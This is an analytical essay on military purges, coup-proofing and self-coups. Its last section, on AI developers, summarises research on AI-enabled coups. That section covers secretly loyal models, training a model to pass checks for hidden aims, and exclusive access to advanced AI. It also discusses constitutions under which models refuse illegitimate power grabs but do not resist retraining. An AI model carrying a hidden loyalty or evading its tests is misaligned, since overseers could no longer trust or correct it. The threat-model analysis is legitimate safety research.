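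The order of events is sometimes less clear than the averages suggest. On 10 December 1967 President Houari Boumédiène of Algeria dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council, including allies of the army's commander, Colonel Tahar Zbiri. Zbiri attempted a coup four days later and failed. Boumédiène then abolished the general staff and took personal command of the forces, and his score rose from 0.427 to 0.59. The first purge had caused the coup attempt that made a larger purge possible. This sequence seems atypical, because scores across the whole sample were falling slightly in the years before a failed coup.

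### Loyalty is hard to observe

Geddes, Wright and Frantz cannot observe officers' loyalty directly, so their indicator of loyalty promotion relies partly on whether the leader favours his own ethnic, tribal, regional or partisan group. This works best where group membership predicts whom officers will support. The indicator would probably miss Yoon's preference for alumni of his high school.

Early retirements are also easy to miss. Timoneda and colleagues describe the purge indicator as counting arrests and killings outside the law. It would not have counted the Peruvian generals of December 1991, because the army retired them without arresting or killing them, although promoting loyal men in their place might have raised the score in another way. Sudduth's wider definition would cover such retirements only if journalists reported a political motive. Both datasets are therefore likely to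 undercount purges that look like routine administration.

Baturo and Olar similarly argue that researchers who study how autocrats manage their officials may lump purges and reshuffles together and overlook less dramatic methods because the dramatic ones are easier to see. Scholars also don't agree on what a purge is, as The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* explains. Some count a purge only if the victim goes to prison or dies, while others include dismissals and demotions. A study using the first definition will find fewer purges, carried out by rulers who already have enough control to jail powerful men.

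Rulers, like researchers, find loyalty hard to judge, because officers who depend on a ruler for promotion all have reason to seem devoted to him. Shared ethnicity is a rough guide, and behaviour in a crisis is a better one. During the attempted coup in Sierra Leone in 1971, Colonel Joseph Momoh passed intelligence to President Siaka Stevens, who soon made him head of the army. Stevens could base that choice on what Momoh had done when the coup might still have succeeded.

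### What coup-proofing does to an army

James Quinlivan's 1999 study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria remains a standard account of coup-proofing. He describes rulers who gave the posts most useful for a coup to men tied to them by family, sect or tribe. They also built armed forces parallel to the regular army, and several security agencies that watched the soldiers and one another. Quinlivan also counts efforts to make the regular army more skilled as part of coup-proofing. A ruler can still let ability count when promoting officers in units that could not reach the palace.

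Ethnic stacking, which means filling an officer corps or its key posts from the ruler's own group, shows both the appeal and the danger of promoting officers for loyalty. Stevens began in late 1968 by taking 80 per cent of army recruits from northern ethnic groups, including his own Limba and the Temne. In 1970 he turned against the Temne and began purging their officers. The army's commander, Brigadier John Bangura, was a Temne, and in March 1971 he took over leadership of a coup attempt that very nearly succeeded. Stacking had helped to provoke the attempt, but it may also have helped to save Stevens, because Limba and Creole soldiers refused to follow the plotters.

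After the failed coup, Stevens had Bangura executed and brought in 200 to 300 Guinean soldiers for protection. He paid the remaining loyal troops to accept the foreigners and give up their weapons, then created a new paramilitary force. His personalization score rose from about 0.25 to 0.58. By then he was much better protected, partly because his own army was less able to act.

Timoneda and colleagues cite several other studies showing that officers often strike first when a ruler changes recruitment or sets up a rival force. The danger is probably greatest during a purge, when its targets know what is coming but still have troops. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge*, find that dictators are more likely to purge members of the founding generation, who are more powerful and have links throughout the regime. Dictators tend to imprison these people, which makes retaliation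 harder. An elected president cannot easily jail a general for seeming disloyal, so the officers he removes may remain free to organise or speak out.

Critics also argue that promoting officers for loyalty produces armies that fight badly. This gives a ruler who risks invasion a strong reason to choose able commanders, even if he trusts them less. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how Saddam Hussein loosened some of his controls after serious defeats in the Iran–Iraq War in 1986, and parts of his army then fought much better. South Korea's army faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, so Yoon should have had reason to care about ability. His four generals might have been both able and loyal, or he might have thought their commands mattered more for holding Seoul than for fighting the North.

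Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that purging senior officers can also discourage domestic unrest, because it shows opponents that the regime can identify and remove powerful enemies. If so, a purge could make a self-coup easier even if the new commanders were no more obedient than the old ones, because fewer people would risk going to parliament to defend it. In South Korea thousands of citizens did go, but Yoon's appointments had looked routine and so sent no such signal.

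### Why weak officers joined Argentina's secret police

Studies of who carries out repression are more relevant to self-coups, because they concern people who act on a ruler's orders. Scharpf and Gläßel (2019), in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, used data on all 4,287 officers who served in autocratic Argentina between 1975 and 1983. They found that officers with poor records were more likely to join the secret police. These men had little chance of promotion in the regular army and took on burdensome, often brutal work to save their careers.

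The regime could offer unpleasant work with good career prospects and see who took it. It didn't need to guess who was loyal, and the officers didn't need to love the regime or share its beliefs. Scharpf and Gläßel therefore explain the poor quality of a ruler's enforcers differently from Egorov and Sonin. In Scharpf and Gläßel's account, good officers stay away because they have better careers open to them, so the ruler need not prefer weak ones.

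In a new book, Scharpf and Gläßel extend the argument to coups. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports that they use career data on 15,000 Argentine officers and case studies from Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Gambia. They argue that fear of a stalled career leads some officers to become a dictator's most brutal agents and others to overthrow him. Recruiting frustrated officers is therefore risky for a leader, because a colonel who will break the law for a promotion from the president might also do so for a promotion from somebody else.

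### What a leader needs for a self-coup

The vizier example can show why coup-proofing results do not carry over directly to self-coups. Suppose a president asks a commander to help him close parliament. As before, the commander gets 10 if the attempt succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 7 if he stays out. With his help, half of the attempts are strong and succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the other half are weak and succeed 30 per cent of the time. A commander who can't tell them apart again values joining at 6, so he stays out. A shrewd commander can tell them apart, so he joins the strong attempts.

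An ignorant officer refuses a gamble whose odds he can't judge. His caution protects the ruler from a coup, but it also means he won't help the ruler close parliament in a self-coup. Only a shrewd officer will help with that, and he is also a danger to the ruler because he might join a coup.

This changes if the president can punish a commander for staying out. If a commander who refuses would lose his post and end up with 5 instead of 7, the ignorant man will obey every time, even when the attempt is likely to fail, while the shrewd man will still obey only when the odds are good. A leader planning a self-coup should therefore care less about how ignorant his commanders are than about how much they would lose if they refused or if he fell. Commanders with much to lose include Zakharov's incompetent subordinates, Argentina's underachieving officers and perhaps Hermoza in Peru, whom Fujimori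 had promoted ahead of more senior generals and who might have expected little from another president.

The Argentine evidence does not show that such men would carry out a self-coup. The Argentine officers joined a secret police that already existed, under a regime that could protect and reward them. A commander in a self-coup has only hours to decide, and if the attempt fails he will face prosecutors appointed by the other side. Concern for his career may then lead him to refuse, especially once he sees other units hesitate. As in Singh's coordination problem, he has to judge which side will win, and having few prospects elsewhere doesn't help him do that.

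The two aims can also require opposite ways of organising an army. A ruler who wants to prevent a coup divides command so that no single general can seize the capital, but for a self-coup he needs someone who can send troops quickly without other commanders' agreement. Bonaparte divided Changarnier's command but later relied on Magnan's control of the Paris army. Fujimori let Hermoza hold three posts at once, which would have been dangerous if he had feared Hermoza more than Congress. The risk was smaller because Montesinos was watching the army for him.

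Finally, incompetence has different consequences in a self-coup than in a war. A bad general can lose a war that lasts years, but a self-coup has to work for only a few days, so a leader may happily accept worse training or supplies in return for obedience. His commanders must still reach the right building before the legislators do, with soldiers who know why they are there. A loyal officer who does this badly might harm the leader as much as one who refuses.

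## Could outsiders have read these purges as warnings, and how often would they have been wrong?

A president can hardly appoint a new army commander in secret, because soldiers have to know whose orders to follow, but he can hide his reasons. People in Peru, South Korea, Brazil and France could therefore see who had been replaced, and by whom, long before anyone tried to seize power. They learned much later, if at all, whether the president had doubted that the men he replaced would obey him.

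### What people could see, and when

Lead time is the time from the day a change became public to the seizure of power. Bolsonaro never signed his decree, so Brazil's lead time ends in the month he showed the drafts to his service chiefs. Germany has no lead time because no domestic seizure of power followed.

| Change | How it became public | Reason given or assumed | Seizure of power | Lead time | What stayed hidden |
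|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, January 1851: Bonaparte dismisses Changarnier | At once, and the Assembly protested | Open quarrel over the Paris troops | 2 December 1851 | About 11 months | The date, and the generals' promise to obey Magnan |
| Germany, 4 February 1938: Hitler removes Blomberg and Fritsch | Decree and newspaper reports | Ill health, younger leadership | None | None | The November conference, and the charge against Fritsch |
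| Peru, July 1990: Fujimori removes Panizo and Salinas Sedó | Changes of command on inauguration day | A new president | 5 April 1992 | About 20 months | Whether Fujimori had any plan yet |
| Peru, December 1991: Fujimori promotes Hermoza, who retires three generals | Public appointment | Continuity in the war on Shining Path | 5 April 1992 | About 15 weeks | Hermoza's part in the planning |
| Brazil, March 2021: the defence minister and three service chiefs leave | Within a day | Dispute over the forces' role in politics | None, but draft decrees in December 2022 | About 20 months | The drafts, and two chiefs' refusals |
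| South Korea, autumn 2023: Yoon appoints four generals | Public reshuffle | Routine rotation | 3 December 2024 | About 13 months | Yoon's private talk of emergency measures |

Fifteen weeks would be enough time for a legislature to prepare, but nobody can calculate a lead time until after the seizure of power. A Peruvian who became alarmed in July 1990 would have waited a year and a half without seeing one, and might have stopped worrying just before Hermoza's promotion. The table also leaves out every purge that was not followed by a self-coup.

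Most of the evidence about motive came from courts and investigators. The minutes of Hitler's November conference became widely known at the Nuremberg trials, and the Peruvian judges' findings on Hermoza date from 2009. Admiral Kim's account of Yoon's question about obedience reached the public eighteen months after martial law. These inquiries happened because the leader had failed or later lost power. If a self-coup succeeds and its leader dies in office, prosecutors may never question his generals, so we probably know the least about purges in these cases.

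*Purging militaries* (Sudduth 2020) describes an expanded version of Sudduth's earlier dataset, now covering 566 leaders in authoritarian countries and 1,007 military purges between 1965 and 2005. She argues that news reports cover most purges, because dictators often want them seen and foreign governments watch their neighbours' armies. The reasons are harder to establish, since a dictator can always say that an officer was incompetent or corrupt. Sudduth therefore includes every removal she can find and separately records the apparent reasons, such as rivalry, criticism of policy, plotting, incompetence or crime. An elected president who plans to break the law has more reason than a dictator to make a purge look routine.

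### How many removals lead to nothing?

Leaders also replace commanders after elections, scandals, lost wars and failed coups. To estimate how often a removal would be a false alarm, we need to know how often self-coups happen at all. Goldsmith counts 147 between 1950 and 2022. Adding up the UN's member states in each of those years gives about 11,000 country-years, so the base rate is about 1.3 per cent per country per year. Including states outside the UN gives more than 12,000 country-years, which lowers the rate only to 1.2 per cent.

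The next step uses assumed figures. Say that leaders remove top commanders in 60 per cent of the years before a self-coup and in 10 per cent of other years. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a removal precedes a self-coup:

(0.6 × 0.0134) / (0.6 × 0.0134 + 0.1 × 0.9866) ≈ 0.075

In whole numbers, 88 of the 147 self-coups follow a removal, and so do 1,085 of the 10,853 years in which no self-coup is coming. Someone who treated every removal as a warning would be wrong about twelve times for each time they were right, and would miss the other 59 self-coups.

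The assumption of 10 per cent is probably too low for dictatorships. Sudduth finds at least one military purge in 18 per cent of country-years in Latin America, 24 per cent in Europe, 25 per cent in Asia and in the Middle East and North Africa, and 26 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Her figures include purges of junior officers, so the rate for top commanders must be lower. But they leave out democracies, where service chiefs serve fixed terms and change regularly. An observer who can't distinguish an early removal from the ordinary end of a term may see a top commander leave in 60 per cent of all years. He would then learn nothing from a departure, and the chance of a self-coup would stay at 1.3 per cent.

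The number of self-coups is uncertain too. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) reclassified the Cline Center's cases and kept only 31. The highest count, 237, comes from adding Goldsmith's 90 near misses to his total. These figures show the chance that a removal precedes a self-coup, with the 60 per cent assumption unchanged.

| Self-coups counted | Removals in 10% of other years | Removals in 25% of other years |
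|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 147 | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| 237 | 11.7% | 5.0% |

Estimates for democracies alone would vary even more, because Pion-Berlin and colleagues find nine self-coups in at least minimally democratic countries, while Chin and Wright count 46 by democratically elected leaders.

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If a warning has a 7.5 per cent chance of being right, a precaution that is certain to work is worth taking when the harm it would prevent is more than about 13 times the burden of taking it. Agreeing in advance where a parliament will meet if soldiers close its building is almost no burden, so it easily passes this test. Impeaching a president because he replaced a general would do much more damage if the warning were wrong.

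### When several signs coincide

A removal is more informative when other signs accompany it. An outsider could check, for example, whether the successor has personal ties to the leader and whether the leader has recently changed the law on appointments. Suppose that, among years with a removal, personal ties appear in 40 per cent of those before a self-coup and 10 per cent of the rest, and that a new appointment law appears in 30 per cent and 10 per cent respectively.

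Before any sign appears, the odds of a self-coup are 147 to 10,853, or about 1 to 74. The removal multiplies these odds by 6 (60 divided by 10), the personal ties by 4 and the new law by 3. This raises them to about 72 to 74, a probability of 49 per cent.

Multiplying like this assumes that the signs are independent, and they probably aren't. A president who replaces his generals often prefers people he knows, and he may change the law to get them, without planning anything illegal. Suppose that personal ties appear after 30 per cent of harmless removals instead of 10, and that new appointment laws accompany 20 per cent of the harmless removals that involve such ties. The multipliers then fall to 1.33 for personal ties and 1.5 for new laws.

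| What the observer has seen | If the signs are independent | If they tend to go together |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a top commander | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Also a successor with personal ties | 25% | 10% |
| Also a new appointment law | 49% | 14% |

Three signs together could therefore mean an even chance or a one-in-seven chance, depending on how often they occur together when nothing is wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the answer would also differ between countries. In Peru in late 1991, an observer could see a new appointment law, a promotion out of order and a hostile Congress. In South Korea in 2023, an observer would have seen little more than a hostile Assembly and a president who tended to promote his old schoolmates.

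### The American dismissals since February 2025

The dismissals of senior officers in President Trump's second term have been public from the start, and people still disagree about their purpose. In August 2025 The Washington Times (2025) listed explanations ranging from "straightforward downsizing" to a purge of leaders "seen as insufficiently loyal".

On 21 February 2025 Trump fired General Charles "CQ" Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking officer, about 16 months into a four-year term. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the head of the navy, the air force's second-in-command and the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether orders are legal, so their removal worried people who feared illegal orders. Military.com's *Fired* (2025) notes that Hegseth, unusually, had no replacements ready for the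 lawyers and asked for nominations.

The removals have continued. General Randy George, the army's chief of staff, left in April 2026, more than a year before his term ended and a few weeks into a war with Iran, according to Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026). By early September, only the Marine Corps and Space Force chiefs remained of the Joint Chiefs Hegseth had inherited, according to Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026). On 28 October, Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director of strategy and plans. Digi24's *Haos la Pentagon* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave no explanation and named no successor.

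Even the total is unclear. Hegseth said in a speech on 30 September 2026 that the Pentagon had eliminated about one in five generals and admirals, through firings or cuts to posts (CBS News, *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department" ... no longer work here*, 2026). *How Hegseth’s Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military* (Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin, 2026) cites his September speech for a figure of 10 per cent fired or forced out. The posts he abolished may explain the difference.

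Hegseth has explained his general aims more than his individual decisions. When senators asked in January 2025 whether he would fire Brown, he said he would review every senior officer on "meritocracy, standards, lethality and commitment to lawful orders", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He had already said on a podcast that Brown and any general involved in diversity programmes should go. In May 2025 he ordered a 20 per cent cut in the number of four-star officers. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration said its cuts promoted efficiency, while critics feared a more politicised force.

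Brooks and colleagues, who are among those critics, write that Hegseth's changes encourage service members "to side with one faction of society against the rest". Hegseth fired Vice Admiral Nancy Lacore without explanation in August 2025, and she won a seat in Congress in November 2026. In The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Brutally Taken Down by Navy Chief He Fired* (2026), she says politically motivated leaders "may be giving him only advice that he wants to hear". A Pentagon spokesman replied that she "continues to falsely claim her dismissal was politically driven".

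These critics mainly allege that Hegseth is making the armed forces partisan and less effective, which could be true even if nobody is preparing a self-coup. How worrying the dismissals look also depends on how one interprets the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Pion-Berlin and colleagues classify it as a self-coup attempt by Trump, and argue that it failed because the military did not back him. Six days after the attack, the Joint Chiefs told all troops that disrupting the constitutional process was against the law. Readers who accept this account have a particular reason to care who sits on the Joint Chiefs, while those who reject it may see a president replacing officers whom his predecessor, Joe Biden, had nominated.

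Taken literally, Hegseth's test of commitment to lawful orders protects officers who would refuse illegal ones. But a leader who wanted to remove those officers could use the same words, so outsiders cannot tell from the test alone whether a purge is a warning.

### Turkey after July 2016

Part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan on 15 July 2016 and failed within a day. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States who had once been Erdoğan's ally. The authorities suspended about 2,700 judges on 16 July and discharged more than a hundred generals and admirals within two weeks. Over the following two years, emergency decrees dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. The official gazette printed their names, generally without individual reasons, so outsiders could see who had been dismissed without knowing why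 the state had chosen a particular person.

Erdoğan called the coup attempt "a gift from God" because it gave him a reason to cleanse the army. His government said it was removing a secret network that had just tried to seize the state. Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, leader of the main opposition party, condemned the attempt but called the state of emergency declared five days later a "civilian coup". Some critics took the speed of the judges' suspension as a sign that officials already had lists of names. Such lists could have come from an old plan to purge the courts or from a long-running investigation of a real conspiracy.

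A failed coup gives a government good grounds for a purge and, as Timoneda and colleagues found, an opportunity to concentrate power, so a single decree could have both motives. Sudduth names Erdoğan among leaders who have increased their political control by purging opponents from their militaries, but that effect doesn't show what he intended in July 2016.

In April 2017, with the state of emergency still in force, Turkish voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. Because Erdoğan gained these powers through a referendum, the change resembles an incumbent takeover more than a self-coup. Anyone counting false alarms would have to decide whether to include the dismissals, and Turks would disagree about the answer.

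The size of a purge can also mislead. Sudduth compared purges in 108 authoritarian countries with the number of civilians their governments killed. Governments killed fewer civilians after purges of more than 100 people, while smaller purges and purges of top officers made no clear difference. She suggests that mass purges remove the middle and lower ranks who carry out repression. If that is right, dismissing thousands of officers could leave a leader with less usable force than quietly replacing three commanders.

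### Signs that separate a purge from routine turnover

The first thing to check is who replaces the removed officers. General George Marshall removed many officers around 1940 to prepare the US Army for war. Frankel (2026), in *Uniformed Conformity*, argues that Marshall wanted abler officers rather than ones loyal to himself or President Roosevelt, and that Hegseth's logic is the opposite. One much-discussed replacement is General Christopher LaNeve, formerly Hegseth's senior military assistant. Trump nominated him as the army's second-in-command before the incumbent had announced his departure, and LaNeve became acting chief when George was removed. Hegseth calls him "a battle-tested leader with decades of operational experience" (Al-Monitor, 2026). LaNeve can be both experienced and close to Hegseth, so his appointment is consistent with selection for ability and with selection for loyalty.

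Checking who was next in line also helps. In Peru, the retirement of three generals would not have looked unusual by itself, but someone with a seniority list could have spotted that Hermoza had retired his own likely successor. This check works less well where presidents normally choose freely among senior generals.

A leader can also change how officials apply the appointment law without changing the law itself, which is much harder to detect than a published decree like Fujimori's. The Insider (2026), relaying a report by the American broadcaster MS NOW, says Hegseth's office blocked officers whom promotion boards had already selected. An unnamed official said that staff searched for the officers online and kept the printouts apart from the boards' files, and that instructions came by telephone. Of 31 navy officers selected for their first admiral's rank, nine reportedly lost their promotions.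 The office reportedly blocked officers for reasons that included Pride Month events, support for COVID-19 vaccination and links to Mark Milley, Brown's predecessor as chairman. A military lawyer said this was illegal because only the president may strike names from those lists. The Pentagon's spokesman answered that Hegseth had acted within his authority. If the account is accurate, an officer's career can stop without a dismissal that outsiders could see.

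Whether a dismissed officer commanded troops near the capital is a better warning sign than rank alone. Such troops mattered to Bonaparte, Fujimori and Yoon. By this standard the best-known American dismissals are less alarming than they look, because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president and commands no troops. Orders go from the president through the defence secretary to the operational commanders, and two of the commanders on Axios's list of departures led forces abroad, one in Latin America and the other in Europe and Africa. The dismissal of the lawyers is harder to discount, since they could be asked whether orders given anywhere were legal.

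An observer who watched only for removals would miss a leader who wins officers over, as Saied did in Tunisia. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* describes how he gave the army a cabinet seat by making a military doctor health minister, and put the army in charge of the response to COVID-19. Both steps had an obvious explanation during a pandemic.

A private question about loyalty would be the strongest warning. Presidents have ordinary reasons to replace generals, but few to ask one whether he would do anything they ordered. If we again assume figures, and say leaders asked this before 30 per cent of self-coups and in only 1 per cent of other years, hearing of the question would raise the chance of a self-coup after a removal from 7.5 to about 70 per cent. But outsiders would hear of it only if the officer told someone in time. The question to Admiral Kim seems not to have become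 public until investigators interviewed him, and an officer who gave the answer the president wanted would have even less reason to talk.

Outsiders can miss the removals themselves, as well as the motives for them. The US Navy normally announces when it fires a commander. In autumn 2026 it removed the leadership of a submarine that had struck the seabed, and the commander of a destroyer, without announcing either removal, according to Head Topics' *Navy Quietly Fires Commanders and Officials, Drawing Congressional Pushback* (2026). Two members of Congress complained that the Navy had not told them about the submarine. Such accidents are an ordinary reason to fire a commander, and nothing reported suggests a political motive. But if a government stops announcing routine dismissals, outsiders can no longer tell what a normal year looks like, which they need to know to recognise an abnormal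 one.

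## Who could refuse inside an AI developer, as an officer could refuse an order?

Soldiers who hung back at the National Assembly could spoil Yoon's plan because he had nobody else to send. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this kind of check. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has always limited what a ruler can do. If AI systems could do these people's jobs and obey one person, that person would no longer need their cooperation.

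Their argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. They assume systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They note wide disagreement about when such systems might exist, but say many researchers and industry leaders thought five to ten years plausible.

### Three risk factors

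Davidson and his co-authors use the term "singular loyalty" for the most overt danger, in which an institution's AI workforce obeys its leader above everything else. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want this, and competition or a crisis can speed its adoption. Defining what an AI system should do instead is also hard, because leaders have real authority and their orders can conflict with law or ethics in unclear ways. In one of their scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.

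An AI system is secretly loyal if it appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced his staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then do the same to its successor, until an army bought one of these systems. Forethought judged in 2025 that making a prominent model secretly loyal without anyone noticing would be very difficult, partly because it would take so much technical work. It would therefore be much easier if obedient AI did that work instead of people.

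The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control much better AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan a power grab, hack military systems or build weapons without workers who might talk. Davidson was less sure of this route in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He thought the most obvious use of exclusive access was to work out how to get loyal systems into the army and government. Singular loyalty could be enough, because a president with an obedient robot army could ignore the courts. Davidson suggested that only a tenth of the systems might need to be loyal if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

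### Why it might not work

A secret loyalty has to stay secret for years. Davidson pointed out that someone could apply a new test to a stored copy of the model five years later and expose the plot. Training records might also reveal it, as might employees with better tools than outsiders have. A president who openly demands loyal systems avoids this problem because he claims to be entitled to them.

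Filan also argued that an executive who builds a model that hides its loyalty from others should worry that it is hiding something from him too. Even a one-in-twenty chance of this might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company could have far better tests than outside auditors, and that an executive who was already selling the model widely had accepted most of the risk. But he conceded that a plotter would need to spread his systems faster than his rivals did, so fear of losing control could still deter him.

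Davidson knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup, which offers some reassurance. He said this was because manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons and because there are many competing suppliers. AI could weaken both protections, but a modern army would still use hundreds of specialised systems, with contractors checking the designs and security staff looking for foreign tampering. Davidson did not know whether one company's AI could control all of that.

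He put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". One way he reached it was to imagine two uncertain steps, each with a 40 per cent chance, but those multiply to 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the risk should be higher still, since either a company or a president might try. He seems to take the danger seriously, but his estimate is little use as a forecast.

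Fear of a coup could also increase the danger of one. A president who feared that an AI company might seize power could put his own allies in charge of it and call this a precaution.

### The staff who might object

In the report's scenario set inside an AI company, nobody is fired for objecting. The company is building a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The finished system will therefore help insert a secret loyalty into its successor if that is legal. Once the system takes over the engineers' work, they lose the say that work gave them.

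Several groups of staff could refuse before that point. No known dismissal of AI staff has been shown to be preparation for a seizure of power, so this table is inferred from the work these groups do.

| Staff | What they could refuse to do | How a leader might get round them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Give a model a hidden or one-sided loyalty | Assign the work to a few trusted people, or to other models |
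| Testing | Approve a model that fails checks for hidden aims | Train the model to pass those checks |
| Security | Give one person private access to a model without safeguards | Claim an urgent business or security need |
| Deployment | Supply a model for an illegal purpose | Hand over a copy for the customer to run |

Davidson thought the people best placed to insert a secret loyalty were those who handle the last stages of training, when a model acquires its character and goals. A plotter would ideally recruit the testers too, but wouldn't need them if the trainers could read the testers' code and so teach the model to pass the tests. This is one reason Forethought recommends dividing development between separate teams and having several people review all the code.

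An engineer may find it harder than an officer to recognise an order he ought to refuse. A colonel told to surround parliament knows roughly what he is taking part in, but an engineer may see only a small change to some training data, with a plausible reason given for it. Refusal inside a developer therefore depends heavily on who can see what. The report recommends that companies log how staff use their most capable models, and that no small group have much better AI for research than everyone else.

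Staff who cannot block a project can still disclose it. As an invented example, suppose each person who knows about a plot has an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that it stays secret is then about 13 per cent if forty people know (0.95^40) and about 77 per cent if five do. Filan suggested that employees help to spread information when they move between AI companies. Davidson thought most of the protection came from employing human beings at all, since a company that asked all its staff to keep quiet about a coup would soon be found out.

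### The model that declines

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, set out the values that the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They write that illegitimate power grabs have needed many hands, including those of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that AI could remove this check by making those people unnecessary. They want Claude to regard itself as one or many of those hands and to refuse, as a soldier could, even if Anthropic gives the order. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold whoever seeks power to account, and whether that person is acting openly.

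The model has fewer ways to resist than an officer. Anthropic wants Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector", which can keep its reasons to itself but must make clear that it isn't helping. It should not deliberately work badly while pretending to do its best. Claude could therefore refuse as openly as Brazil's army chief did, but it should not stall as some South Korean soldiers did. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude, for now, to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Davidson and his co-authors, however, would have AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

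Claude also should not fight its own retraining. The first aim listed in Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* is that the model should not undermine appropriate human oversight. This is sensible because a model with bad values might also believe it was resisting tyranny. But it means the model can keep refusing only as long as the people who control its training allow it.

Critics of the constitution have noticed the same dependence. An article in Lawfare objects that a political constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, which Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make the text hard to amend, because it will certainly need changing. He is probably right, but easy amendment also makes the text easier to weaken. Fujimori could rewrite the rules on army command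 by decree, and an AI company's leaders may need even less than a decree to rewrite its constitution.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) approaches the problem through limits on use. Its red-line principles rule out using OpenAI's models for severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. These limits would cover much of what a self-coup involves, though OpenAI does not base them on the idea that power grabs need many people's cooperation. They are also partly promises about the company's own conduct, and a leader can break a promise about deployment without retraining a model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives them as an example of public commitments that go beyond model behavior.

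OpenAI also says it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society, because that would make OpenAI the judge of morality on a very broad scale. This is a serious objection to relying on a model's conscience, since whoever trains it gains influence over everyone who uses the model. But a model trained to follow instructions within set limits may comply with a harmful order that nobody foresaw.

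In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law, a standard set outside the company. They call an agent that would commit crimes for its employer an "AI henchman". In high-stakes settings such as government, they argue, developers should design agents to refuse actions that break core constitutional or criminal law. They also propose that the law impose duties on the agents directly.

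A law-following model would help most against flagrantly illegal orders, such as arresting legislators to stop a vote. It would help less against legal preparations, such as the decree that let Fujimori keep Hermoza in command, which it could have drafted without breaking the law. The law can also become unclear in a constitutional crisis, when both sides claim it supports them. Davidson suggested that a model could predict how supreme court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. He added that condition because the judges themselves could otherwise stage a coup.

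Filan worried that such systems might obey the law too well, pointing out that the United States began by illegally breaking away from Britain. Davidson accepted that even a careful version might lock in too much. Still, a model that refused to help either a president close parliament or rebels break away would leave today's legal order at least as well protected as it is now.

### How much leverage staff still have

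OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how much power staff could have when they acted together. Within days of the board dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within a week and most of the board left. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs and OpenAI could not have carried on without them.

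But the staff used this power to support their chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him. Many also had a financial stake in the company's survival. Nothing about this was illegal, and the employees may have been right about the board. Still, the episode is a poor example of refusal, because it shows that a workforce can strengthen a chief executive as well as restrain him.

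An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had more than 1,100 signers when it launched in July 2026, more than the number who signed at OpenAI. But signing an open letter does not stop any work, and the total does not show how many signers hold posts that a power grab would need, or how many would refuse an order.

Developers' own figures suggest that staff are becoming less necessary for at least some of the work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

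OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. Both companies also have commercial reasons to present their models as impressive researchers.

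Staff probably keep most of their collective power for now, even as automation takes over more of their work. If people do only a tenth of the steps in building a model, but every model has to pass through one of those steps, a strike would still stop the company. But automation first reduces the number of people who hold that power, and a leader can more easily choose, persuade or replace a few people than several hundred.

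### A smaller purge, or none

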